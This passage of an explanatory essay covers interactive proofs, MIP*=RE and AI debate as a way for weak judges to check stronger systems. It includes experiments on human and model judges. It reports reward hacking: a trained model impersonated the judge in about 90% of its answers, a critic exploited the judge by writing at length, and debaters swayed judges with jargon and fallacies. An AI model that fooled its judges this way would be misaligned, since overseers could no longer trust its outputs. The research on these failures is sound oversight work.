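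Machine checking also doesn't give anyone the understanding that mathematicians get from reading a proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considers the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but says no human understands it yet. Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand at least parts of the argument. Someone who only wants to know whether the 744-state machine halts doesn't need that understanding.

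It may matter for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the problem. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists conditions that include a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge will get the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

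## How a weak checker can test answers from stronger systems

A certificate lets a simple program confirm an answer that took a huge search to find, but many true answers have no known certificate short enough to read. A checker can confirm some of these by questioning the system that produced them. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. The checker has limited time and can toss coins. The system it questions, the prover, may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The exchange has to meet two conditions:

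- If the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules will very probably convince the checker.
- If the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker, except with a small probability.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover only has to give the renaming. But nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs, as Garg (2026) notes in *Proving Computation Integrity*. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) describes an interactive proof that lets a prover show that two graphs are not isomorphic.

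Take two graphs with the points A, B, C and D. In the first, the lines form a chain, A–B–C–D. In the second, A is joined to each of the other three. The prover claims that the graphs are different, and the checker tests the claim in rounds:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It renames that graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the checker started from.

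Here the prover is always right, because only the second graph has a point with three lines. If the graphs had thousands of points, the prover might need an enormous amount of computing, but the checker would still only have to shuffle the points' names and compare one answer with its coin flip.

Now suppose the claim is false because the second graph is also a chain, B–D–A–C. A shuffled chain looks the same whichever graph it came from, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess, and it is right half the time. The chance that it guesses right in every round is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds, about one in a million for 20, and about one in a trillion for 40.

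The coin tosses are essential. If the prover could predict the checker's questions, it could write down the whole conversation in advance, and that text would be an ordinary certificate. Goldreich and colleagues point out that without coin tosses, interactive proofs can confirm only what short certificates can.

Checkers can confirm far more if they can toss coins. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1990 result that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems in PSPACE. A program can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, although it may need exponential time. They include the question of whether a computer with a given amount of memory ever halts. Nobody can wait for a machine with a million bits of memory to go through 2^1,000,000 states, but a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a checker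 of the answer without that wait.

### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a scheme in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

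The million-bit machine shows how a debate can shrink a huge computation. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the machine is still running after 2^1,000,000 steps. If she is right, it has returned to an earlier state and will never halt. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice states the full contents of the machine's memory at the end and at the halfway point.
2. The other debater, Bob, says which half contains a mistake.
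3. Alice states the contents at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. After a million halvings, a single step is left, and the judge checks it against the machine's rules.

If Alice has told the truth throughout, Bob cannot win. If she has lied, the halving leads to a step that the machine could not have taken.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with the best possible play, a debate of this kind lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE. A fast judge who reads only one side's evidence can settle only problems with short certificates. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge doesn't need to read the whole debate, and the number of steps they must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

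The theorem assumes that the debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power, because they have to know what the machine's memory contains after an astronomical number of steps. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob can win the debate about the machine because he can work out where Alice went wrong. He may not be able to do this if his computing power is limited. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a fast test to find out that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell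 which. Alice divides whichever range Bob challenges into ten again, and he will probably end up challenging a true claim.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which has also appeared in experiments with people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with it. Bob now only has to estimate the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of the error.

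In the example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% probability. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, Bob gives each part 99% and is off by one point, so Alice earns very little from her false argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general, with computing power comparable to Alice's. For an honest Alice to win, two assumptions have to hold:

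- Alice can correctly answer every smaller question that her argument might lead to.
- Her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on its conclusion.

An argument from many studies can be stable. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be seriously flawed, most of the remaining studies would still favour the drug. A chain of ten steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and it could be any of them, each step is still 90% likely to be right, but the conclusion never follows. A long formal proof is such a chain, so the scheme would save a judge little work in checking one, though a proof checker can handle it.

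If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Stability therefore affects how useful the scheme is, but false arguments fail even without stability. An early preprint defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. The last three authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

### Two provers who share entanglement

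A checker can question two provers separately, as police question suspects in separate rooms, so that neither can adjust its answers to fit the other's. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start.

Suppose two provers claim that the points of a graph can be divided into two groups so that at least 90% of its lines run between the groups. The checker picks a line at random and asks each prover which group one end of that line belongs to. To pass, the provers must give the same answer if they are asked about the same end and different answers if they are asked about different ends. Honest provers can pass at least 95% of the time. If every division has at most 60% of the lines running between the groups, no provers can pass more than 90% of the time. The checker needs only two one-word answers per round, however large the graph is.

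The provers may also share entangled particles. Measurements on these can agree in ways that no prearranged plan could produce, although the provers cannot use them to send messages. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains that this lets provers win some games more often than they could without entanglement. This can help dishonest provers cheat, but it also lets honest provers do more, so the checker can ask harder questions.

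Ji and colleagues proved that a fast procedure can turn the text of any program into a question game for two entangled provers. If the program halts, the provers can win with probability 1. If it runs forever, no strategy wins more than half of the time, so provers who falsely claim that it halts have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20 games in a row. The checker's work depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs before it halts, which could be longer than the age of the universe.

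The result MIP\* = RE means that two classes of problems are the same. MIP\* contains the problems that a fast checker can settle with several entangled provers. RE contains the problems for which a program can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time. The halting problem is in RE because a program can confirm that another program halts by running it until it stops.

No real provers could play all these games, because the amount of entanglement they would need has no computable limit. If we could calculate from a program's text how much entanglement was enough, we could try every strategy of that size and so solve the halting problem.

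### Why the game does not cover programs that never halt

Suppose there were also a game that entangled provers could win whenever a program never halts, but at most half of the time otherwise. Then one could settle any halting problem by alternating, as in the earlier search through PA's proofs, between running the program for one more step and trying more strategies for the provers, gradually allowing larger quantum systems and greater precision. Eventually either the program would halt or some strategy would win more than half of the time, showing that the program never halts. Turing proved that no method can settle every halting problem, so there is no such game. The same argument rules out any scheme in which a program can list the provers' possible strategies and calculate how often each one wins. In Charlesworth's game, the CheckMate of a solver that is never wrong runs forever, so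 an overseer who cannot prove that it does gets no help from the halting game.

The condition about listing strategies is necessary. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) uses a different mathematical model of entanglement, in which the provers may share an infinite quantum system. A program can't list all their strategies, but it can gradually rule strategies out. These provers can convince a fast checker that a program never halts. They can't also do the same for every program that halts, because the two games together would again solve the halting problem.

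### Experiments with human judges

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who reads one chatbot's answer and asks it follow-up questions is using what researchers call consultancy. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people in five set-ups for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In the debate set-up, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person chose a statement before and after reading. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy set-up, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

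The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so guessing again at random would also have raised its score. Its final score matches 53 correct choices out of 92, which is not clearly better than chance. Combining judges into groups and weighting their votes by confidence gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Skilful presentation can also mislead people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case. The researchers applied these tactics equally to the right and the wrong side, and they moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study kept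 only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. It also had no group without a debate, so it doesn't show that people would judge better from a single adviser.

### Experiments with weaker models as judges

People are too slow to judge millions of answers during training, so developers would often use a weaker model instead. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

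*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers compared this setup with a consultancy in which the strong model defended its own answer. Many earlier studies had instead forced the adviser to defend a wrong answer half of the time.

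Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

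These judges faced models that had not trained against them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to decide which answers earned a reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, which approved more and more answers while fewer of them were right. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

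When Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic, rewarding it more when the judge approved less, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward depended on the true answers. But in early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so they had to limit its critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. A program could verify the answers to their problems, and debate may work less well on problems where this isn't possible.

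### Whether checking is easier than producing

All these schemes assume that checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. One objection is that this is sometimes false. Writing a secure program can be easier than confirming that someone else's is secure, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while the checker has to look everywhere. Rice's theorem seems to support this objection.

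The usual reply is that a cautious checker can ask for a program that obviously halts and reject any other. A program might look fine and still contain a trick, but a second system can look for it and point it out. Confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it. For example, if the second system claims that a certain input makes the program crash, the checker can run the program on that input.

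This works better for claims that a flaw exists than for claims that there is none, because the critic may find nothing only because the flaw is too well hidden, as with the factors of x. People know of few flaws that stay hard to confirm after someone has pointed them out, but this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, since people might not recognise one if they met it. Researchers can partly test how rare they are by looking for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, especially in software, where carrying out an attack shows that the flaw is real.

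The reply is strongest when the producer has to supply the evidence, as with certificates and stable arguments. But if a stronger system reported that Antihydra never halts and could not give an argument the checker could follow, the checker would have to leave the question open.
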